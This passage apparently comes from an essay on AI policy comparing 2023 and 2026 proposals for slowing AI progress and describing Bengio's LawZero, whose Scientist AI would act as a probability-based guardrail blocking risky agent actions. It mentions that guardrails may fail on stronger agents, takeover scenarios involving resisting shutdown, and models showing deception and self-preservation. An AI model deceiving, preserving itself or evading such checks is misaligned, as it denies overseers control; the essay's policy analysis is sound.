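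In 2023, the scientists wanted governments to be able to stop an exceptionally capable system once it showed worrying abilities. Chan and colleagues would let governments act earlier, by limiting how fast capabilities may grow even if no particular model has caused alarm. Their proposal would also let governments intervene inside a company, where AI might be improving its successors months before the public sees a product. The 2023 paper proposed that regulators track model development and supercomputer use, but it included no option to pause particular research workloads.

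The international proposals have grown too. In October 2023, Bengio and colleagues wanted national institutions to be able to help create international agreements, but did not say what the agreements should contain. The 2026 authors want tools to check compliance with agreements on the pace of AI progress. They cite the AI Futures Project's Plan A three times in their advice on verification and deterrence. These citations are the best evidence that advocates of a slowdown have influenced a roadmap, though they show only that the authors found the work useful.

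However, the newer paper is more softly worded, and in it the authors tell governments to weigh the risks of an explosion against the downsides of delayed progress. The authors who work at AI companies would probably not have signed a call for a ban. The authors explain their urgency by saying that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, which wasn't true a year earlier.

### LawZero and Bengio's own position

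In June 2025, four months before he signed the statement, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that tries to build safer AI. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate how likely a claim is to be true and leave the decision to someone else.

One planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent is about to run a program on a hospital's network, and Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that this would cause serious harm. If the hospital has set the limit at 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the action. This requires an accurate estimate, but Scientist AI doesn't need a motive to stop the agent.

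The guardrail's accuracy is uncertain because it would have to judge the plans of agents that may be more capable than anything in its training. Advocates of a halt can therefore repeat their objection that methods may fail on stronger AI. A company in a hurry could also choose not to use the guardrail. Still, the design avoids one step in the usual takeover scenario, because a system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off.

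Bengio founded LawZero on the premise that research can succeed, which moves him away from the halt advocates. However, his remark about AI that is incapable of harming people fits both the statement and the laboratory. He said he started LawZero because the leading models had begun to show deception and self-preservation, so he too was responding to the behavior of AI systems rather than to a critic.

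Bengio gave the same reason for urgency when the second safety report came out in February 2026. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", meaning that nobody could now deny the risks completely. Skeptics could instead take the remark as an admission that the 2023 warnings went further than the evidence then supported.

Speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair, he told Transformer that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, as they had with nuclear weapons, because each wants the others to follow rules. He didn't expect a treaty from that month's summit in India and didn't call for a halt. He also complained that people pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. Ethicists would agree, but might point out that the report he was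 launching has no section on either subject.

He said "I really don't know" when asked whether researchers would solve alignment before AI transforms the world. He added that he was not confident enough to retire and leave the work to others.
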